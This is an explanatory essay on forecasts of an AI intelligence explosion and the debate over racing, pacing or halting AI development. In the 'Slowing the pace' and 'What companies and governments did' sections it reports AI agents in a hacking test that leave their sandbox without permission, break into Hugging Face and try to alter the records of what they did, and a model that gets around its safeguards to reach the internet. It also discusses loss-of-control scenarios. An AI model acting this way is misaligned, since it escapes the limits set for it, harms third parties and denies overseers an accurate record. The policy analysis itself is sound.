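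AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the scenario it described, AI does nearly all research and development, and a feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2023, a little over half of the respondents gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but only a minority called it likely. The argument covers all technology, so it sets a higher bar than faster progress in AI alone. Respondents were judging whether the argument was sound, not when any of it would happen.

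Interviews can show why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

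Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, so many people who took the risk seriously weren't convinced that an explosion would happen. The most common reason for doubt was a shortage of computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. A shortage of data came up in five.

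Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder. One PhD student argued that even experts can't tell in advance which idea will transform a field, so it would be hard to train an AI to do so. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would have difficulty rejecting the bad ones.

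Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Some participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics added that the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics also face pressures, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

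The counts are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, some through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who find the subject silly were less likely to be invited and probably less likely to accept. A single author sorted the answers into themes, with help from Claude on some questions. The interviews took place before coding agents spread rapidly in 2026, which might have changed some minds.

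### How earlier forecasts have fared

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did the best-known study of older predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

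This track record is a good reason to distrust a date based on intuition alone, but it doesn't show that AGI will always be 20 years away. A forecast that is repeated every decade will eventually come true. Most of those forecasters also lacked the measurements of steadily improving systems that forecasters have now.

Recent panels have instead tended to underestimate AI progress. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026, the Institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

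A forecaster who was wrong about AI's test scores may still be right about when AGI will arrive, since tests consist mostly of easily checked work, at which AI improves fastest. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A forecaster therefore can't tell from surprisingly high scores how many years earlier to expect AGI.

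Experts underestimated AI's progress on mathematical problems, but at about the same time they overestimated how much it would help in everyday work. Before its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, METR asked specialists in economics and machine learning to predict the result. Both groups expected AI to cut the time per task by nearly 40%, but it slowed the programmers down.

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

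The grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Averaging within each category first gave 58% to 66%, but averaging over all the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures, which were also less flattering to them. Even so, they were grading their own forecast. The scenario was somewhat too fast about 2025, but that is weak evidence for or against its boldest claim, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year.

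In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months *ahead* of the scenario. Both results can be right, because the grading covered many measures of progress, while the new comparison uses METR's estimate of the speed-up at a single company. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the lead could disappear.

The group's dates have moved both earlier and later, as they should when forecasters respond to evidence, so a reader who took any one update as settled would soon have been wrong. Kokotajlo's published median for an automated coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 by April, and by November he expected the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The forecasts will soon be tested again, because in half of the simulations that match METR's estimate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by about February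 2027.

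## Arguments that AGI must be built quickly

Someone who expects AGI within a year or two could want developers to speed up, slow down or stop. Those who want more speed give four main reasons: a rival might otherwise build AGI first, people may die waiting for it, careful developers have to stay ahead of careless ones, and an early start would make the takeoff gentler.

### A rival will get there first

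Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a race in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His reasoning runs like this:

1. Superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever has it.
2. A lead of one to three years will be enough, and perhaps a lead of a few months.
3. China can compete, and will make a great effort once its leaders understand what AGI means.
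4. A dictatorship with superintelligence could conquer other countries and make its own rule permanent.
5. So the United States and its allies must get there first, with a comfortable lead.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion that November. MeriTalk reports that the commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In September 2026, amid calls for an AI slowdown, President Trump made a similar point: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the remark in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and argue against racing.

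Whether a small lead is decisive depends on how much AI speeds up military research. Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, so his figures are consistent.

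The lead seems to be much shorter. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2025, it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, lagged by about three months. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years of normal progress, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual. For a three-month lead, it would have to advance 80 times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepts that the argument depends on such acceleration, since he says a lead of mere months could be decisive *if* there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

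The growth equation gives a similar result. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, seven months behind. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about three times as good. If *r* (the returns to research effort) is 1.39 after full automation, as in the 17-month example, the leader's software is about 70 times as good by the time its quality has doubled nine times. If *r* is 0.80, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times.

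Even a 70-fold lead in software would not win a war by itself. To defeat a nuclear power safely, the leader would have to disable its weapons before it could retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by finding hidden submarines or sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. They also cite others who think spies would soon erase any lead. Drones and missile interceptors would also need factories, which take time to build.

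There is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting businesses and public services to use AI. The Commission called the United States and China "neck and neck", but The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* shows that the phrase referred to important new technologies in general. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

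None of this rules out a secret project, and China's leaders could change their minds. Aschenbrenner expected them to start racing once they saw AI replacing software engineers and American companies building trillion-dollar computing clusters; he never claimed that China was already racing in 2024. But if American progress would persuade China to race, speeding up could create the rival that is supposed to make speed necessary.

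Speed also does little to protect a lead from theft. Aschenbrenner thought security at American companies was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished AI system that could do AI research. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, perhaps reach superintelligence first. If American companies worked faster, China could steal these sooner. Better security and stricter chip controls would lengthen the lead without speeding up anyone's AI research. Aschenbrenner's premises therefore support protecting the lead at least as strongly as they support hurrying.

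### When the race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They argue that a state would then have to get past three dangers to win:

- **War.** If China expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. It would hold off if it didn't understand the threat, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race itself. The first contradicts the premises, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third means that America might lose.
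- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive lead requires very rapid improvement, which leaves the least time to check whether the AI is safe.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI could also use it at home, and might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The table ranks the outcomes for one state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

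| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, but in a trust dilemma it is better only if the other state races too. If the outcomes of a trust dilemma, ranked from worst to best, were evenly spaced in value, each state should hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could therefore prevent a race that neither side wants by showing each state that the other is holding back.

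Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That may be true of a separate government programme, but a company could automate its research in the same data centres that serve its customers. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable, because a state that broke it could win the race before the others reacted. A faster explosion would increase the incentive to cheat as well as the danger of racing.

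Whether racing is worth the danger depends on numbers that its advocates rarely give. Suppose racing raises America's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and a Chinese victory would be a tenth as bad as losing control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds no more than 2 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control, the limit rises to 10 points. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship almost as much as extinction can therefore accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about the dangers and still want to race.

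Aschenbrenner also replies that a lead would make AI safer. In a close race, he says, neither side could risk slowing down, but a country two years ahead could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to work on safety. A country seven months ahead could do this too, but it would use up almost all of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the winner would use its lead this way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. The reply also works only if the country gains its lead without skipping the safety work that the lead is supposed to make time for.

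### Delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, argued in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument is that people die of things AI could cure and slower progress would delay the cures, so nobody should slow AI down.

The next day, another writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow medical AI, and what Andreessen had to say about the people AI could kill. Both questions identify gaps in Andreessen's argument. A government could restrict the most powerful general systems while encouraging AI that designs drugs. If delay makes a catastrophe less likely, it may prevent more deaths than it causes.

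Nick Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or roughly 60 million a year. A simple sum shows how much safety a year's delay would have to buy:

1. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives.
2. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths.
3. 60 million ÷ 82 million is about 0.7. The delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

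A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore save more people than it cost, while one that cut it from 10% to 9.5% would not. The result depends on several assumptions:

- **AI would prevent every death.** If it prevented half of them, the delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.4 points.
- **The launch would otherwise succeed.** If a 20% risk of extinction remained, a fifth of the people whom an earlier launch might have saved would die in the catastrophe instead. The threshold would fall to about 0.6 points.
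- **Every death counts equally.** This is reasonable if AI would restore everyone to youthful health, but less so if it would give a 90-year-old five more years and a child eighty.
- **The delay lasts a year and changes nothing else.** In reality, a pause could drag on, or other dangers could grow while people waited.
- **Only people now alive matter.**

The calculation doesn't assume that the cures arrive quickly. If they took twenty years to spread, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year, and about the same number of people would eventually miss out. So the argument requires AI to become extremely good at medicine, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. An explosion would mainly affect who benefits, because without one the first people saved may be today's children instead of today's patients. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*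 cautions that even with an explosion, daily life could take far longer to change than the technology inside AI companies.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient anyway. He counts years of life instead of deaths. The average person has about 40 years left, and someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old could expect to live about 1,400 more. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

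(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. It comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, and almost nobody has to make that choice. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long it would be worth waiting while safety research reduced the risk. The best delay is

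*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the risk today and *s* is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The annual chance of dying is *m*<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 and 1/1,400 for the two death rates, the formula gives these delays:

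| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

These percentages are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. When safety research is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worth it, so the best choice under the formula is to accept even a 50% chance of extinction immediately. When safety research is fast, most of the benefit of waiting comes within a few years.

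But the formula overstates the urgency. It converts an average of 40 remaining years into a 1-in-40 chance of dying every year, or 2.5%, when only about 0.7% of people die each year, because most deaths come in old age. With the actual death rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of nearly twelve years instead of eight months. The justified delay would be somewhat shorter if the calculation included the aging of today's population during the wait, but it would still be years long.

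Bostrom also considers models in which safety research goes fastest just after developers have built AGI, because they can then test the real system. In these models, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait for months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An intelligence explosion would make the wait much harder, because a company would have to stop when its AI was improving fastest and a competitor might be only months behind.

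Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for "AI accelerationism" and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits only the first half of Bostrom's advice. Bostrom also says his models don't support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

People also differ in how much they have to gain. A dying patient may reasonably accept a 20% risk, but a healthy child could wait decades for better odds. Launching early would impose the patient's choice on the child. Many patients also have children and grandchildren and want the world to continue after them. Counting only the patients' own remaining years leaves this out.

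Counting future people changes the result far more than any adjustment to the formula. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) thought the number of possible future lives was vastly larger, because people might settle much of the reachable universe. Each year of delay would then prevent an enormous number of lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

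The two papers are consistent, since the later one deliberately considers only people who already exist. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to analyse the view that also counts future people, but might never get round to it. Someone who gives future people even modest weight should be much more willing to wait than his table suggests.

### Careful developers must be at the frontier

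People who expect others to build dangerous AI can try to stop them or try to build it more carefully themselves. OpenAI's founders chose the second option. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter added that the company had to be at the leading edge of AI because work on policy and safety alone would not be enough.

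Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company gave a more technical reason, that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so the people working on them need such models. Combined, the two companies' reasoning runs like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not careful people take part.
2. Careful people can make it much safer only if they work with the best models and have influence over the industry.
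3. So careful people should build AI at the frontier.

Some evidence supports the second premise. For example, the supervision method that Claude agents found didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. But researchers can get access to a model without building one themselves. METR was able to study Anthropic's research without training a rival model, though only because Anthropic let it in, and a less careful company might have refused.

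The history of these companies suggests that careful developers do affect the pace of AI, contrary to the first premise. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release a competitor. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it, but launched a public chatbot in March 2023. OpenAI's founders had wanted an alternative to Google, and within eight years of its founding three companies were competing where there might have been one.

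Additional developers can increase the danger even if all of them are careful. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If four companies judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 34%. With five companies, it is 41%. A careful company reduces the danger if it replaces a careless one or persuades others to be careful, but it may increase the danger if it only adds to the number of developers.

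Good intentions also don't guarantee good results. Axios reports several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during tests. On the other hand, Bostrom thinks one of the least harmful ways to pause would be for the leading company to spend its lead on extra precautions, which only a company that is ahead can do. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. OpenAI's charter offers a partial solution by promising that the company will stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and will help it instead. But the charter leaves the details to be agreed later, so rivals can't count on the promise.

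This argument depends less on an explosion than the race argument does. If AI improves gradually, careful companies can still develop safety methods and show regulators what is practical, and they can do much of this from second place. In an explosion, being second might be useless, so it matters more that a careful company leads. But believing that second place might be useless also gives every other company a reason to hurry.

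### An early start makes the takeoff slower

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), written for OpenAI, Altman argued that building AGI sooner could make the takeoff slower. The reason is *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power that is larger than today's AI can make good use of. Suppose chip companies keep making more and better chips while AI research stands still. When somebody finally works out how to build AGI, they can run it on all that hardware at once. His argument has three premises:

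1. Computing power keeps accumulating whether or not AGI exists.
2. The more of it there is when AGI arrives, the faster AI will improve afterwards.
3. A slower takeoff is safer, because people have more time to adapt.

If all three are true, starting early has an advantage. If the hardware for running AI keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be 6.25 times as much after a two-year delay. A company that could have run 20 million artificial researchers if AGI had arrived without the delay could run 125 million after it. Some of their work would overlap, but the company would also have more hardware for experiments.

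The first premise is the weakest. Chip companies produce so many AI chips because AI companies buy them, and AI companies buy them because AI keeps getting better. A pause that convinced investors AGI was far away would probably reduce those purchases. A pause would be much more likely to create an overhang if it stopped AI training but left chip production and research on algorithms alone. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong. He warns that in the extreme case, people could eventually build superintelligence on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. This is a good reason for a pause to cover hardware too, but it isn't necessarily a reason to build AGI quickly.

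Altman's later conduct fits poorly with the argument that AGI should arrive while hardware is scarce, because he has tried to make hardware more plentiful. In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

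Altman could reply that hardware already in use isn't an overhang. If companies train larger models as soon as they get new chips, AI improves in visible steps and no hidden reserve of computing power builds up. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a sudden jump in a single model's ability, but not to the worry about an explosion driven by automated research. A chip that answers customers' questions today could run an artificial researcher tomorrow, so all the chips a company owns matter, whether or not they are idle. Large chip purchases may bring AGI sooner, but they also let AI improve faster once AGI arrives.

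The overhang argument also conflicts with the race argument. If takeoff will be slow anyway, slowing it further gains little. If an early start can slow takeoff, the country that reaches AGI second has more time to catch up, so a lead of a few months is less decisive.

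## Arguments that the time to slow down or prepare is short

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion and wants the United States to race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears the same feedback loop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called on the industry to slow down. An explosion would make being first more valuable and carelessness more dangerous, so expecting one doesn't settle which to worry about more. Among people who choose caution, some want governments to prepare, others want companies to slow down, and others want all work towards superintelligence to stop.

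### Preparing before it starts

The argument for preparing now relies on a difference in speed. Chan and colleagues make it roughly like this:

1. Automated AI research might soon set off an intelligence explosion.
2. An explosion would move faster than governments normally make policy.
3. Some safeguards take years to set up.
4. So governments need to start on them now, because once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

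Governments move slowly by this standard. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful AI models, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. In the 17-month example, where AI already does all AI research, software would get about 16 times as good in the time between the law's signing and its taking effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

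AI could also speed up some threats more than the defences against them. It might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments. The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies by requiring them to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budgets. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The second is to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as limits on how much AI may improve in a given period, or the ability to pause particular research in a data centre. The third is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, medical defences and safeguards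 against governments that misuse AI.

This argument needs only a modest probability of an explosion. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage would be $300 billion and a $1.5 billion defence programme would prevent a tenth of it. The programme would save $30 billion in an attack, so it is worth paying for if the attack is more than 5% likely. If the programme would prevent only a hundredth of the damage, the attack would have to be more than 50% likely. A small probability can therefore justify a measure only if the measure would prevent enough damage relative to its cost.

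Many of the proposals would be useful even if no explosion came.

| Measure | Use without an explosion | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research | Better forecasts, earlier warning of accidents | Paperwork, possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Isolated networks for risky tests | Fewer break-ins by AI agents | Slower experiments |
| Medical defences | Protection against natural epidemics | Public money |
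| Tools to verify an agreement | Support for narrower treaties | Intrusive inspections |
| A limit on how fast AI may improve | More time for ordinary regulation | Delayed benefits, power for whoever sets the limit |

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, would support much of this list. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, but they warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their warning applies mainly to the last row, so a government could start on the other measures without deciding who is right about an explosion.

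### Slowing the pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes its main request, that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

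The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that becomes necessary, so people could sign the letter without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary.

By September Amodei thought it had, for two reasons. He said AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a hacking test that each was supposed to take alone. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

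His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study them to learn how to prevent such behavior. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

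This is a better argument than a general plea for caution, because it is clear what the time is for. But a year or two is long compared with the American lead over China. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep going. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, when the American companies are nine months behind their original schedule. Whether American companies slow down gradually or stop completely for a while, they can't delay by more than their lead without Chinese companies passing them.

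So the plan works only if China slows down too, or if something holds it back. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and better safeguards against copying American models. If Chinese developers depend on copying, slower American progress would also slow them down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that fewer chips won't make a trailing country want to stop racing. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the trailing country keeps going until it comes to fear a catastrophe more. This suggests that America should share more information about accidents with China. Sharing this evidence can work together with chip limits, which affect China's capabilities rather than its motives.

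The same article points out that an agreement would be hard to check. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, if China let them in too.

### What companies and governments did

Support from the industry came quickly. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion inside a company.

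OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards to reach the internet. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company could easily get around a limit based on perplexity alone, because later training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text.

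Anthropic took two further steps the same day, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

The 14-day wait slows progress only a little for now, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, they lose just under five days of progress. If it would let them work ten times as fast, they lose nearly 13 days. The wait would slow progress more as the feedback loop got stronger, though never by more than two weeks per model. It would also set a minimum length for the improvement cycle, which Ord calls the generation time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports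 that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

*Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when training was supposed to start, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is safe to begin. Evaluators inside the company could check the planned start date and the safety decision, but only if they have enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

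Governments have been less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown and called the fear of AI a "hoax". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post. Later in September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

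When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the United States also announced a channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other, and a continuing dialogue on AI. Amodei (2026) welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast anyone builds AI, though shared incident reports could give both governments a reason to discuss limits.

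### Stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute MIRI, think that slowing down is not enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and can't reliably tell what it has come to want.
2. A superintelligence made this way would probably want things that leave no room for people.
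3. Nobody could learn from a failure, because the first serious one would kill everyone.
4. Nobody knows how much further AI can advance before this happens.
5. So every country has to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares would put even small collections of advanced chips under international monitoring and ban research into more efficient algorithms. Without that ban, a limit on chips would soon become too loose. If algorithms got three times as efficient each year, the same chips would do about 240 times as much after five years. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that countries might have to use force against a country that refused to stop.

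Their argument doesn't depend on an explosion, because steps 1 to 3 would hold even if AI took decades to become superintelligent. But an explosion would make step 4 much worse, because a government that planned to stop just short of the danger might have only days to recognise it and act.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter appeal, which attracted a much wider group. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The statement doesn't call for a ban on other AI, and people can support it without believing that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. But it doesn't specify which systems the ban would cover, which would matter a great deal if a company could go from permitted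 AI to superintelligence within months.

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first objection depends on whether everyone would stop. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. He also notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it weren't.

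They disagree most on that last question. If researchers can fix dangerous behaviour in today's models and the fixes keep working in more capable ones, gradual progress is a reasonable way to learn. If the fixes fail only once a model is strong enough to resist correction, years of success with weaker models would be falsely reassuring. Amodei's extra year or two would help only in the first case. A ban would delay some of AI's benefits, though it could exempt narrow medical AI.

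### Who holds the brake

A government with the power to stop dangerous AI can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to have more power over AI research, warn that a badly designed rule could let officials slow down every company except a favoured one. Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that the leading companies can agree on the pace of progress, but such an agreement could also protect them from newer rivals.

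The US government has already used such a power. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline, because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that the supposed workaround was to ask the model to fix some code, and that older models had easily found the same weaknesses. A week later both models were still offline. If this account is right, the government stopped two leading AI systems within days for a poor reason.

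Clear rules would make this harder. A law could specify in advance which test results justify a halt, require independent experts to confirm them, and let the company appeal to a court. But each safeguard takes time, and an intelligence explosion would leave little. A government might have to choose between waiting for a court, which might be too late, and acting first, which might repeat the mistake of June.

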